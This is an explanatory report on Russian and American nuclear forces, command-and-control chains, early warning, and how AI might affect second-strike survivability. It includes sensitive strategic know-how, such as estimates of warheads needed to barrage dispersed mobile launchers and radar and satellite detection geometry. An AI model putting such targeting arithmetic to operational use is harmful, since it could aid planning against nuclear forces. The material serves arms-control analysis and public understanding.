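# Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, US–Russian nuclear command and control, and artificial intelligence

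## The two nuclear forces and their chains of command

The Strategic Missile Forces, often called the Strategic Rocket Forces in English, are the branch of the Russian military that operates land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads from Russia to the United States in about half an hour. Together with missile submarines and long-range bombers, they make up Russia's nuclear triad. The United States has the same kind of triad. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that the two countries own almost 86 percent of the world's nuclear warheads. About 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide, nearly all of them Russian or American, are on missiles kept at high alert.

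Each country has also built a network of satellites, radars, command posts, radio links and people around these weapons. The network is designed to detect an attack, warn the country's leaders and carry their orders to the launch crews. Computers have done part of this work since the 1950s. The effect of newer software, including artificial intelligence, depends on where in the network it is used.

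### Missiles and warheads

The usual public count of Russian nuclear weapons comes from the Nuclear Notebook, a column in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that the Strategic Missile Forces had about 324 nuclear-armed ICBMs in March 2026. They estimate that these missiles could carry up to 1,092 warheads, of which about 892 are deployed. The force has three missile armies, with 12 divisions and about 41 regiments. Leonid Ryabikhin, in a paper for the Nautilus Institute, writes that its central command post is 30 metres underground at Vlasikha, near Moscow, and is in constant contact with combat posts where almost 6,000 officers are on duty.

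The rows of Kristensen and colleagues' table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* add up to 126 missiles in silos and 198 on road-mobile launchers, heavy vehicles that can leave their garrisons and disperse. The silos hold 40 SS-18s (old, heavy, Soviet-built), 50 Topol-Ms, 24 Yars and 12 older rockets fitted with Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle. The mobile launchers carry 180 Yars and 18 Topol-Ms. The table's subtotal of 327 also includes three missiles at Yurya that carry no warheads and serve as backup transmitters of launch codes.

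The SS-18 accounts for the entire difference between 1,092 warheads and 892. Each missile can carry ten warheads, but Kristensen and colleagues assume that Russia put only five on each to stay within a treaty limit. Under the same assumptions, 558 of the 892 deployed warheads are on mobile launchers.

The SS-18s may no longer be in their silos. The analyst Pavel Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026), lists 310 missiles: the same 198 mobile ones, but 112 in silos, with no SS-18s and more Yars and Topol-Ms. The youngest SS-18s date from about 1992. Podvig could find no flight test after 2013, and the Ukrainian factories that made the missiles stopped helping Russia after 2014. He also argues that with ten warheads on every SS-18, the ICBMs alone would carry about 1,370 warheads, against a treaty limit of 1,550 for the whole strategic force. Empty silos would also bring the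 launcher total close to the 540 that Russia declared in 2022.

The SS-18's age and the lack of tests are better reasons for doubt than the treaty arguments. The first treaty argument overlooks half-loaded missiles. The second is weak because Kristensen and colleagues include the SS-18s and still arrive at 557 operational launchers, which is closer to 540 than the 575 on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Current status* page. Satellite pictures show the silos intact, but it is hard to tell from them whether there is a missile inside.

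The Sarmat, the replacement for the SS-18, was due to enter service in 2018. Russia announced a successful test on May 12, 2026, the first known success since April 2022. The Russian authorities claim that 90 percent of the Strategic Missile Forces' weapons are modern, meaning Russian-made rather than Soviet-made. In *For Putin, Increasing Russia's Nuclear Threat Matters More Than the Triad's Modernization*, Starchak (2026) points out that this is two percentage points more than a year earlier and well short of a plan to finish modernizing by 2024. He expects deploying even thirty Sarmats could take about ten years.

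The American force is smaller on land and larger at sea:

| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | about 4,400 | about 3,700 |
| Deployed on land-based missiles | about 892 | about 400 |
| Deployed on submarine missiles | about 704 | about 970 |
| At bomber bases | about 200 | about 300 |
| Basing of land-based missiles | 126 in silos, 198 on road-mobile launchers | silos only |
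| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | about 1,020 | about 1,300 |

The Russian column uses the *Bulletin*'s count. The Washington Times (2026) reported the American stockpile and the retired warheads in June. The breakdown of deployed American warheads comes from Kristensen and colleagues (2024), who also listed about 100 shorter-range bombs at bases in Europe. The total has hardly changed since then, so the proportions should still hold. Half of Russia's deployed strategic warheads are on land-based missiles, compared with about a quarter of America's, so Russia has more to lose if an attack reaches its missile fields before a launch order does.

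### The end of New START

Analysts used to check estimates like these against official numbers. New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, required both to exchange data on their forces, and allowed each up to 18 on-site inspections a year. It expired on 5 February 2026. Grey Dynamics' *Signal and Substance* notes that this ended the only remaining verification regime for the two strategic arsenals.

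Inspections and data exchanges had stopped before the treaty expired. Inspections were halted in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, so the last figures it supplied, for 1 September 2022, were 1,549 warheads on 540 deployed launchers. By January 2025 the State Department could no longer say whether Russia had kept to the limit during 2024. It thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number at times, but had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded it by a large number. The treaty's expiry in February 2026 ended the limit itself and the legal right to request data and inspections.

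For the first time since 1972, there are no limits on the strategic weapons that the two countries may deploy. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, a paper for the Union of Concerned Scientists, warns that they could field hundreds more warheads within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia's deployed arsenal would grow by up to 60 percent if it loaded all the warheads it could. They estimate that loading the bombers would take hours or days, fully loading the submarines could take months, and changing the warheads on every ICBM could take several years. So the fast part of any build-up would happen outside the Strategic Missile Forces.

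In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. The United States turned down the offer, and an assistant secretary of state called the treaty a "bad deal". Russia has indicated that it will stay within the limits for now anyway.

### What NC3 does

NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications: the people, procedures, sensors and links through which a state watches over its nuclear weapons, orders their use or holds them back. The term is American, but Russia has to do the same work. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, count over 250 components in the American system. Many of them began as separate programmes that nobody designed to fit together. In the order in which an attack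 would call on them, the tasks are these:

1. *Keeping forces ready.* Crews train, technicians maintain the missiles, and planners prepare the options that a leader may later have to choose from. This goes on every day, attack or no attack.
2. *Detecting.* Satellites pick up the heat of a missile launch, and radars then track the missile in flight.
3. *Assessing.* Officers at command centres work out whether the signal is real, how large the attack is and where it is heading.
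4. *Deciding.* The leader confers with advisers and chooses a response, which may be to wait.
5. *Transmitting.* The order goes out to silos, submarines and bombers over several channels at once, since an attacker will try to cut them. On the American side the Global Operations Center in Omaha sends it as an Emergency Action Message, and command aircraft stand by in case the ground stations are gone.
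6. *Executing.* The crews receive the order and launch.

The Pentagon divides nuclear command and control into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. Cortino and Murphy expect these to become hard to separate in a crisis, when officers have little time and conflicting reports.

Two demands, which American planners call "always/never", conflict at every level of the chain of command. The system must always carry out a launch that the president orders, however badly it has been damaged, and it must never allow one by accident or without the president's authority. Extra channels and quicker procedures help a real order get through. Locks and cross-checks help prevent an accidental or unauthorized launch, but each one can also fail and block a real order.

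### Who can order a launch

In the United States it is the president. Advisers may take part in a conference beforehand, but no second official has to agree.

In Russia the president also decides, though probably not alone. The president, the defence minister (Andrei Belousov in 2026) and the chief of the General Staff (Valery Gerasimov) each have a portable terminal called Cheget, which newspapers call the nuclear briefcase. It connects to Kazbek, the automated command network of the nuclear forces. BusinessLIVE (2022) says the briefcase links the president to the top commanders, and through them to the missile forces. This description suggests a secure conference line that can also carry an authorisation, rather than a launch button.

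Accounts differ on who must agree to a launch. Kristensen and colleagues write that one of the other two holders has to co-sign an order from Putin, while Russian Life (2025) says both must confirm it. An older Federation of American Scientists page, *Strategic Command and Control*, says the General Staff holds the codes and could launch with or without political permission. This claim is about physical ability rather than procedure, so it doesn't contradict either of the others. But it would mean that political control over the generals depends more on their obedience than on technical safeguards.

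Russia does not publish the procedure. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a 2001 book that Podvig edited, is the most detailed open description. According to its notes, there is "almost no information" about the Russian system, and the chapter draws on a few unclassified reports, especially a 1995 book by the American researcher Bruce Blair. Much of what newer articles say about Cheget and Kazbek closely resembles this account, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

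One detail in the chapter supports the idea of shared authority. The Soviet system would accept a launch order only after the early-warning centre had sent a "missile attack" signal. In a first strike, there would be no incoming missiles to prompt that signal, so officers at the General Staff's central command post would have to generate it by hand, which required an order from both the supreme commander and the defence minister. This made it impossible, or at least very awkward, for a leader to start a nuclear war alone. Podvig was more definite on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), writing that the Soviet general secretary did not have sole authority and that "the designers made sure of that". Any claim that today's Russia kept the arrangement is an inference from the Soviet design.

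### The preliminary command

Soviet designers put a separate step between the warning and the launch order, the preliminary command, which is easy to mistake for a decision to fire. Russia appears to have kept this step.

In peacetime the links of the command system are disconnected, so a launch order probably could not pass through them. If satellites report launches and radars confirm them, a "missile attack" signal goes to the General Staff, and terminals called Krokus show senior officers the apparent size of the attack and where the warheads will probably land. The signal also activates Kazbek, which connects the president with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If the president then issues the preliminary command, duty crews connect the links, and the system can carry a launch order and the codes that unlock the weapons. Chatham House describes this step, which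 does not launch any missiles, as unlocking the chain of command.

The launch order is separate from the preliminary command. It contains a code that proves it is genuine, a code for the chosen plan of attack and the release codes for the weapons, and it travels from the General Staff's command post down to the launchers. A president can give the preliminary command without ever following it with a launch order. In a crisis, a president could also give the preliminary command before any warning arrives, as part of putting the forces on high alert.

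A leader with a few minutes to think can therefore take a step that is reversible. Podvig's 2019 post emphasizes this, drawing on notes from and conversations with Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission since the 1960s. According to Khromov, the order to retaliate could follow only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, so a false alarm might have triggered a preliminary command but not retaliation. In the 2001 chapter, however, the confirmed warning is enough for a launch order.

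In Podvig's later account, the preliminary command also authorises the military to retaliate without further word from the president if certain conditions are met, including nuclear explosions on Russian territory and, probably, a loss of contact with the leadership. The earlier chapter treats that authorisation as a separate act, which the president would most likely perform at the same time. Either way, the president may have handed over part of the decision by the end of this step.

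### Automated, automatic, and the person in the loop

Kazbek is an *automated* system. Machines route the messages, check the codes and display the data, but a person must give the order. An *automatic* system completes its sequence without anyone acting. The Russian warning network probably has an automatic part. If the number of signs of an attack passes a threshold, the satellite warning may go straight to the top of the command system before officers confirm it. English writing on Russian forces often uses the two words interchangeably, and so describes a computer-assisted network as a doomsday machine.

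Three related terms describe a person's role in an automated action. With a human *in the loop*, the action cannot happen until somebody approves it. The preliminary command is an example, since the links stay disconnected until the president acts. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while somebody watches and can stop it. Soviet engineers planned this for Perimeter, the backup system whose command missiles broadcast the launch order in flight. Once switched on, it would have launched those missiles after a set time unless someone told it to stop. By all indications the Soviet Union never deployed that version, partly because the stop order might not get through. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene. For example, when a Perimeter command missile transmits its order, silo missiles can launch without any action by the crews who normally control them.

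Perimeter appears twice because human involvement differs between its two steps. In the version Russia is believed to have, a person at a command centre must order the launch of the command missiles, after which the silos can respond with nobody involved. Calling the whole system "human in the loop" would be true but would hide the fact that launch crews have no role in the second step, so the label is meaningful only when applied to a particular step.

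In a 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons, the United States objected that the phrase "human in the loop" obscures what autonomy means, because many weapons already in common use involve very little human action. Cortino and Murphy find no legal framework that binds nuclear states to keep a human in the loop, although some leaders have made political statements on human control.

### What "AI" covers

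People use the word for at least three sorts of software, and in a nuclear command system they would go wrong in different ways.

Fixed rules are instructions that engineers write in advance, such as sending an alarm if a certain number of launches appear. The threshold in the Russian warning network is one such rule. An inspector can read and test a rule, but it fails in cases that the engineers did not anticipate.

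Engineers train a machine-learning program by showing it thousands of labelled images or signals, and it adjusts its internal numbers until it sorts them correctly. This works well for spotting vehicles in satellite pictures or predicting when a part will wear out, because examples are plentiful. There are no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so a program meant to recognise one must learn from tests, simulations and false alarms. Its errors are also harder to trace, because nobody wrote the rule that produced them.

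Large language models are also built with machine learning, but they train on enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise reports or draft a plan. An agent is a language model with tools that let it search databases, run programs or send messages through many steps with little supervision. A staff officer could use one to summarise large amounts of intelligence for a commander. The danger is that the summary reads well but is wrong or omits a crucial report, and the commander has no time to check the originals.

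Any of the three can affect the outcome without handling the launch order. A fixed rule can trigger the call that wakes the president, and a language model could shape what the president's advisers believe before they join that call.

### How far AI has got

As far as outsiders can tell, AI has not moved very far into US nuclear operations. Writing in *War on the Rocks* in June, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They mention continuing work only on the cybersecurity of NC3. Otherwise, the Pentagon is putting AI into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for recent operations in Iran.

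Kristensen and Korda reach a similar view, more tentatively, about nuclear states in general. They consider it clear that machine learning already contributes to many NC3 systems. They report an assumption that it is used mainly for support jobs, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and not for launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis. Secrecy makes that assumption hard to test. It may also soon be outdated for the United States, because the modernisation plans in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review already included "advanced decision support technology".

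The good evidence on Russian command and control covers conventional forces rather than nuclear ones. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws on Russian military journals and more than 150 Telegram channels and groups. It finds that the war in Ukraine has shifted effort from one grand automated command system to small programs that solve a problem at the front. Drones now carry out up to 80 percent of Russian fire missions, and a program called Glaz/Groza turns their footage into targeting data for artillery, cutting the time between detection and impact from hours to minutes.

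The Russian military rates its AI for images, sound and sensor data at 6 to 9 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. It rates its AI for language processing at 1 to 3, which means it is still experimental. Developers partly make up for this by adapting publicly available foreign models, including Mistral, Qwen and LLaMA, and running them on closed military networks. Under Russian doctrine, AI processes data and offers forecasts and recommendations, but commanders make the decisions.

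How much of this applies to the Strategic Missile Forces is guesswork. If the ratings are honest, image and signal analysis for early warning would be the easiest thing for Russia to add, and a language model that advises the General Staff would be a long way off. Russia's institutions are another reason to expect delay. CSIS blames the country's slow progress on Soviet-era state institutes that are good at building missiles but bad at software, and on developers who still collect requirements on paper questionnaires.

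## Keeping missiles able to survive a first strike

If enough missiles would survive a first strike to retaliate, a president can wait after an alarm to see whether warheads land, and so learn whether the alarm was false. If most of the missiles would be destroyed, the president is under pressure to launch on sensor reports alone (launch on warning) or to give subordinates launch authority in advance in case the leaders die (predelegation).

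A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. In a 2026 interview with the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, the policy researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy described three ways to take it away from a rival. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal at once, disable the network that carries launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival still fires.

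### Silos, launchers and garrisons

Silos rely on hardening rather than concealment for protection. Pimpale (2026) writes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that destroying one takes almost a direct hit, ideally with a nuclear weapon. He also cites 2017 work by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who found that modern missiles are much more precise than those of the Cold War, so hardening protects silos less than it used to. Russia is adding air defences to its upgraded silos, along with a perimeter system called Dym-2, whose automated grenade launchers and remote-controlled machine guns might stop saboteurs but not a warhead.

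The 198 road-mobile launchers rely on concealment to survive a first strike. They can move at night or under cloud and park under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. Kristensen and colleagues report that at least five mobile divisions have a laser called Peresvet, officially for "covering up their maneuvering operations", which may mean blinding spy satellites. StrategyPage's *The TEL That Hides Its Tracks* (2012) reports that in 2012 Russia announced a device that covers a launcher's tyre tracks and lays false ones, but released no details.

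All this helps only after the launchers have left their garrisons. A table from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists nine launchers per mobile regiment, so the whole mobile force amounts to about 22 regiments. A launcher in its garrison is as easy to find as a silo and much easier to destroy. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Rare Look Inside a Russian ICBM Base* (2019) described a base near Novosibirsk with no vehicle garages, where Yars launchers stood in the open, usually under camouflage. In 2026 construction at several garrisons was still slow or stalled, and entire brigades were stationed on temporary concrete. The mobile force's safety therefore depends on how early the decision to disperse it is made.

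### How far a launcher can get

Finding a dispersed launcher requires telling it apart from other vehicles. RAND's *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* describes one procedure, designed for a high-altitude drone. A radar first detects every vehicle moving above a set speed over a wide area. Software discards the ones that don't look military, and a radar in imaging mode then takes pictures of the rest.

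Machine learning could improve the sorting and bring in other data. A radio intercept might place a regiment in a district, a radar track might show heavy vehicles leaving it, and a satellite picture might show an object the length of a launcher under a net. None of these alone would justify a strike, but together they shrink the area to search. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more of this material than its analysts can read, and public parades provide plenty of pictures for training. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* reported a secret American research effort to use AI to track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. China and Russia are investing in the same kind of work, according to FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020).

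When a satellite spots a launcher and then loses it, the area where the launcher could be grows with the square of the time since the sighting. At 40 km/h, the launcher could be anywhere within 6.7 kilometres after ten minutes, a circle of about 140 square kilometres. After an hour, it could be anywhere within 40 kilometres, a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres.

The relevant delay runs from the last sighting of the launcher to the warhead's arrival, so it includes the analysis, the decision and the flight. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) calculated how many warheads an attacker would need. He assumed a flight time of 14 minutes for a submarine missile fired from 4,000 kilometres away, and a 100-kiloton warhead that destroys a launcher within 2.875 kilometres. One such warhead covers 5.75 kilometres of road. With China's average of 0.17 kilometres of road per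 square kilometre, an attacker needs eight warheads for a launcher moving at 40 km/h. If the road network is so dense that the attacker has to cover the whole circle the launcher could have reached, the number rises to 16. The other rows below apply Li's method to different delays.

| Last sighting to impact | Possible area | Roads in it | Warheads to cover the roads | Warheads to cover the whole area |
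|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 140 km² | 24 km | 4 | 8 |
| 14 minutes | 270 km² | 46 km | 8 | 16 |
| 1 hour | 5,000 km² | 850 km | 150 | 300 |
| 90 minutes | 11,300 km² | 1,900 km | 330 | 680 |

Li concluded that the United States could spare enough warheads to destroy China's force of about twenty missiles if it knew where they were. For Russia, destroying 198 launchers at eight warheads each would take 1,584 warheads, more than the roughly 1,370 that the United States deploys on all its land-based and submarine missiles. That estimate is probably too high, since launchers from one regiment may be close enough for their circles to overlap, and if launchers move at 20 km/h, Li's figure falls to between two and four warheads each. But the calculation assumes that the attacker knows every launcher's position at the moment of firing.

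Revisit time, the gap between one satellite pass and the next, matters more than anything else in the table. According to StrategyPage, spy satellites pass over a launcher's operating area every 90 minutes, and at that interval the barrage is hopeless. AI can cut the time analysts need, but only more satellites can shorten the gap between passes.

Roads can both help and hinder a search for mobile missile launchers. They limit where a heavy vehicle can go, and the designers of Discoverer II, an American radar-satellite project that Congress ended in 2000, planned to use this. Their software would follow a vehicle from one radar frame to the next, predict its track along the road and, at each junction, put a possible track on every exit. If the vehicle disappeared, the software would mark that spot as a hiding place. But a launcher might have driven on out of the radar's sight, and after four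 junctions with two exits each, it could be on any of 16 roads.

Buildings and trees along roads also block radar. In Li's example, a launcher 3.1 metres high and 2.5 metres wide drives three metres from a row of ten-metre buildings. To see it, the satellite has to be at least 51 degrees above the horizon, since tan θ = (10 − 3.1) / (2.5 + 3). The radar also cannot see the ground almost directly beneath it, where the angle is above about 70 degrees, so the satellite has roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting the launcher. On a road with trees on both sides, the chance is close to zero. The radar's moving-target mode cannot detect a parked launcher, so once the launcher stops, the searcher has to find it again in images.

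False detections would increase the number of targets an attacker has to strike. If a program recognised 95 percent of launchers and mistook one lorry in a thousand for a launcher, then in an area containing all 198 launchers and 100,000 lorries it would find 188 launchers, miss ten and report 100 lorries as launchers. One convincing decoy for every launcher would add nearly 200 more targets. A stricter program would report fewer false targets but miss more real launchers, and the ten already missed could carry 30 warheads if they were armed with Yars missiles.

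### The argument over near-total success

Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Claims that technology is about to end it predate the current interest in AI. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* dates one prominent claim to 2006 and notes that the same two people made it again 17 years later. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, Lalwani and Winter-Levy considered whether AI would end it and mostly concluded that it would not. Pimpale thinks that could change by the mid-2030s for a country with a large enough lead in AI.

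Much of the case for "no" is that an attacker would have to find and destroy the launchers almost without fail. If each launcher had a 99 percent chance of being found and destroyed, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 198 would be about 14 percent. For a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95 percent chance against each launcher, and would have to deal with the silos and submarines at the same time. Nobody can rehearse such an attack against the real targets. Lalwani asks whether a president who heard that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons "with 100% certainty" would believe it.

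The defender can also respond, often cheaply, with netting over roads, decoys and faster driving, none of which requires a country to match its rival's AI. *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, simulated constellations of radar satellites that could track mobile launchers. It found that such a constellation would need 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap or already available countermeasures would still defeat it.

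Pimpale replies that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper, for the leading country only, by doing most of the engineering and paperwork in aerospace. His evidence doesn't show that automating this work would be enough. Research and administration make up between about half and 70 percent of spending at Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, the two launch companies whose accounts he uses. If AI did all of that work for free, production would still cost 31 to 51 percent of the original total, so a tenfold cut would also require production to become at least two-thirds cheaper. Pimpale expects savings there too, because some production work is white-collar and components are expensive partly because of engineering and paperwork, but this part of his forecast is less certain. Cheaper satellites would also still be unable to see through trees.

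The hardest part of the disagreement to settle is how quickly AI will improve. The countermeasures argument holds only if the weaker side has time to notice and adapt. Lalwani concedes that a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves too quickly for rivals to keep up, could change the assessment. The political scientist James Fearon is more confident, contending in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability.

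### Could AI make the oceans transparent?

Missile submarines are the strongest reason to doubt that a disarming strike could work. Seawater blocks most radio and radar waves, so searchers rely mainly on sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single one could make the attack fail.

The idea of a "transparent ocean" is that AI could detect submarines by combining signals too faint to use separately: underwater sound, the slight disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and the surface wake of a moving submarine. Pimpale would add satellites with lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light and might find even stationary submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Satellites would give only occasional positions, so underwater drones would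 have to follow each submarine.

Two former US officials disagree in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* about how long submarines can stay hidden. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, is "profoundly worried". He doubts anyone will be able to hide a vessel hundreds of feet long from the sensors now coming, and says the United States cannot count on hiding one even for the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control at the National Security Council, doesn't think submarines will become easy to detect soon, but he says even a 10 percent increase in risk might change how the United States deploys its forces.

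McGuire's argument is about signal and noise, and the defender can change both. A navy can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. A network that covers the whole ocean also needs sensors in waters where the other side can sabotage them. Still, his worry has a precedent. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the Atlantic.

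According to the Russian International Affairs Council, longer-range missiles later allowed Soviet submarines to stay in protected waters near home. Russia's submarines still generally operate close to its territory. A breakthrough in anti-submarine warfare would probably hurt the United States more, because it keeps well over half of its deployed warheads on submarines. Russia has more to fear from progress against mobile launchers.

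### Missile defence and precision weapons, seen from Moscow

Missile defence matters here because a first strike would leave fewer Russian warheads to intercept. No existing system could stop a full Russian attack. Winter-Levy mentions an American plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and perhaps block North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. A defence would have a better chance of stopping thirty warheads from ten surviving launchers.

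Sergei Karakayev, who commands the Strategic Missile Forces, says in Interfax's *Russia upgrades its strategic systems* that the American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland have "almost zero" effect on his forces, because their interceptors lack the energy to catch intercontinental missiles. But he also says that Russia upgrades its missiles to neutralise future American defences. This fits the observation by Kristensen and colleagues that Russian leaders have long believed American defences could one day threaten Russia's ability to retaliate.

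The Moscow analyst Dmitry Stefanovich (2025) writes in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* that non-nuclear weapons are becoming able to do strategic jobs that once required nuclear ones, and that large satellite constellations with AI analysis can help to aim them. Russia therefore wants arms control to cover nuclear and non-nuclear, offensive and defensive weapons together. Stefanovich also writes that American missile defence prompted Russia to develop new delivery systems, which Washington then used to justify developing its own arsenal.

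Pimpale expects governments that believe their deterrent is weakening to build more weapons and rely more on launch on warning, even if the technology they fear does not work yet. The United States has little reason to reassure them. Vaddi explains that it wants other countries to have a stable second-strike capability in peacetime, but in a nuclear war it would want to be able to find and destroy their forces.

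### The attack on Russia's bombers

In June 2025, in an operation known as Spider's Web, Ukraine attacked strategic bombers at Russian airfields with drones it had smuggled deep into the country. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay in Kritik Bakış, says the operation hijacked Russian telecommunications, and quotes an analyst comparing a $500 drone with a bomber worth tens of millions of dollars. Its damage estimates are Ukrainian, so they call for some caution.

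The bombers were at known airfields, so the attack required no breakthrough in searching, and Russia was looking for threats in the wrong place. The attack did little to weaken Russia's ability to strike second, because bomber bases account for only about 200 of roughly 1,800 deployed strategic warheads and the aircraft do not normally carry nuclear weapons. Within the missile force, mobile launchers on open concrete are uncomfortably similar targets. A small drone could not break into a silo, but it might well damage a launcher under a camouflage net.

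Moscow had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. Under its 2024 doctrine, possible triggers include attacks on critical military infrastructure that would disrupt a nuclear response. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, and the essay treats this as a failure of deterrence. A simpler explanation is that Russia could safely hold back because almost all of its ability to retaliate was intact. If missile garrisons were attacked in the same way during a war with the United States, Russia's leaders would be much less sure that their ability to retaliate was intact.

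## Detecting a missile attack

Russia can disperse its mobile launchers or launch on warning only if it learns of an attack while the warheads are still in flight. Satellites give the first warning, and ground radars detect the missiles once they rise above the horizon. The United States uses the same combination, but its geography and satellites give it more time.

### From plume to impact point

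A burning rocket engine gives off infrared radiation, most strongly at wavelengths of about 2.7 and 4.5 micrometres. Podvig (1994), in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, calculated that the exhaust plume is bright enough for a detector of modest sensitivity to detect. Distinguishing the plume from the glare of sunlit clouds and ground is harder. Shipler (2022) quotes the physicist Theodore Postol, who compares this to finding an ant in a photograph of rocky terrain.

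American satellites look down at the Earth and cope with the glare by using many small detector elements, each covering a small area. The first Soviet satellites, called Oko, avoided the glare. They looked sideways past the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile appeared against cold space. This works only when the satellite is close to the horizon as viewed from the missile. The largest angle above the horizon that still works, α, follows from

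cos α = (R + c) / (R + b)

where R is the Earth's radius (6,378 kilometres), c is the height of the cloud tops (about 10 kilometres) and b is the height at which the engine burns out. With burnout at 200 kilometres, α is about 14 degrees. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, estimates that each Oko satellite was in a suitable position for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage of the American missile fields took at least four. The full constellation had nine, mainly so that sunlight could not blind every satellite on watch at the same moment.

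Once a missile's engine stops, its plume disappears and radars take over from the satellites. Because the Earth is curved, a radar can't detect an object 1,000 kilometres up until it is about 3,700 kilometres away, a distance that a warhead moving at six or seven kilometres a second covers in nine or ten minutes. The warhead is already coasting when the radar detects it, and gravity determines almost all of its remaining path. Software can therefore predict where it will land by fitting a curve to a series of radar measurements and extending it to the ground. Radars measure trajectories more accurately than satellites do, so they also provide the better estimate of how large the attack is.

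### Minutes of warning

Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, compared the two countries' warning times across a range of attacks. His results, with the flight time for land-based missiles from the 1994 article, look like this:

| | Attack on the United States | Attack on Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time, land-based missile | about 30 minutes | about 30 minutes |
| Flight time, submarine missile | about 25 minutes | about 15 minutes or less |
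| Time left when both satellites and radars have detected the attack | 20 to 25 minutes in most cases | 15 to 17 minutes, sometimes 10 |

The United States has radars in Greenland, Britain and Alaska, close to the path Russian missiles would take. Russia's radars are much nearer to the targets they protect. American submarines can also fire from waters near Russia, while Russian submarines don't patrol close to the American coast.

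Without early-warning satellites, Russia's warning of a land-based attack would fall from about 30 minutes to the 10 to 17 minutes that radars can give. The loss is smaller for submarine missiles. Postol (2022) puts the radar warning for these at seven or eight minutes. For a 15-minute flight, a satellite that detected the launch immediately would roughly double that. Podvig argued in *Russia lost all its early-warning satellites* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2015) that satellites add little time for deliberation in such attacks, and that Oko could not detect submarine launches. These positions are compatible because 15 minutes is also very little time.

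Radars alone could still detect a large attack and show where it was heading. But Russia's leaders would have no warning during the first part of the flight, and no second kind of sensor to confirm the radar data before the warheads landed. Soviet planners accepted limits like these because they wanted the system to detect an attack big enough to threaten their ability to retaliate, rather than every isolated launch. They chose not to have Oko detect submarine-launched missiles because those missiles alone did not seem a serious threat to Soviet forces.

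Podvig considered a former gap in radar coverage towards the Pacific tolerable because the only American missiles that could exploit it, on the older Trident I submarines, were not suited to a disarming strike. That reasoning is weaker now because their successor, Trident II, is much better suited to one.

### Russia's satellites

The last two Oko satellites failed in the autumn of 2014, and Russia had no replacement until it launched the first of a new type, Tundra, in November 2015. It has launched six so far. Headlines in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive* report four working satellites in January 2024 and three in March 2025. In Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025), posted on 28 December, Podvig concluded that Russia might have only one left, Cosmos-2552, which itself seemed to have missed an orbit correction due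 in November.

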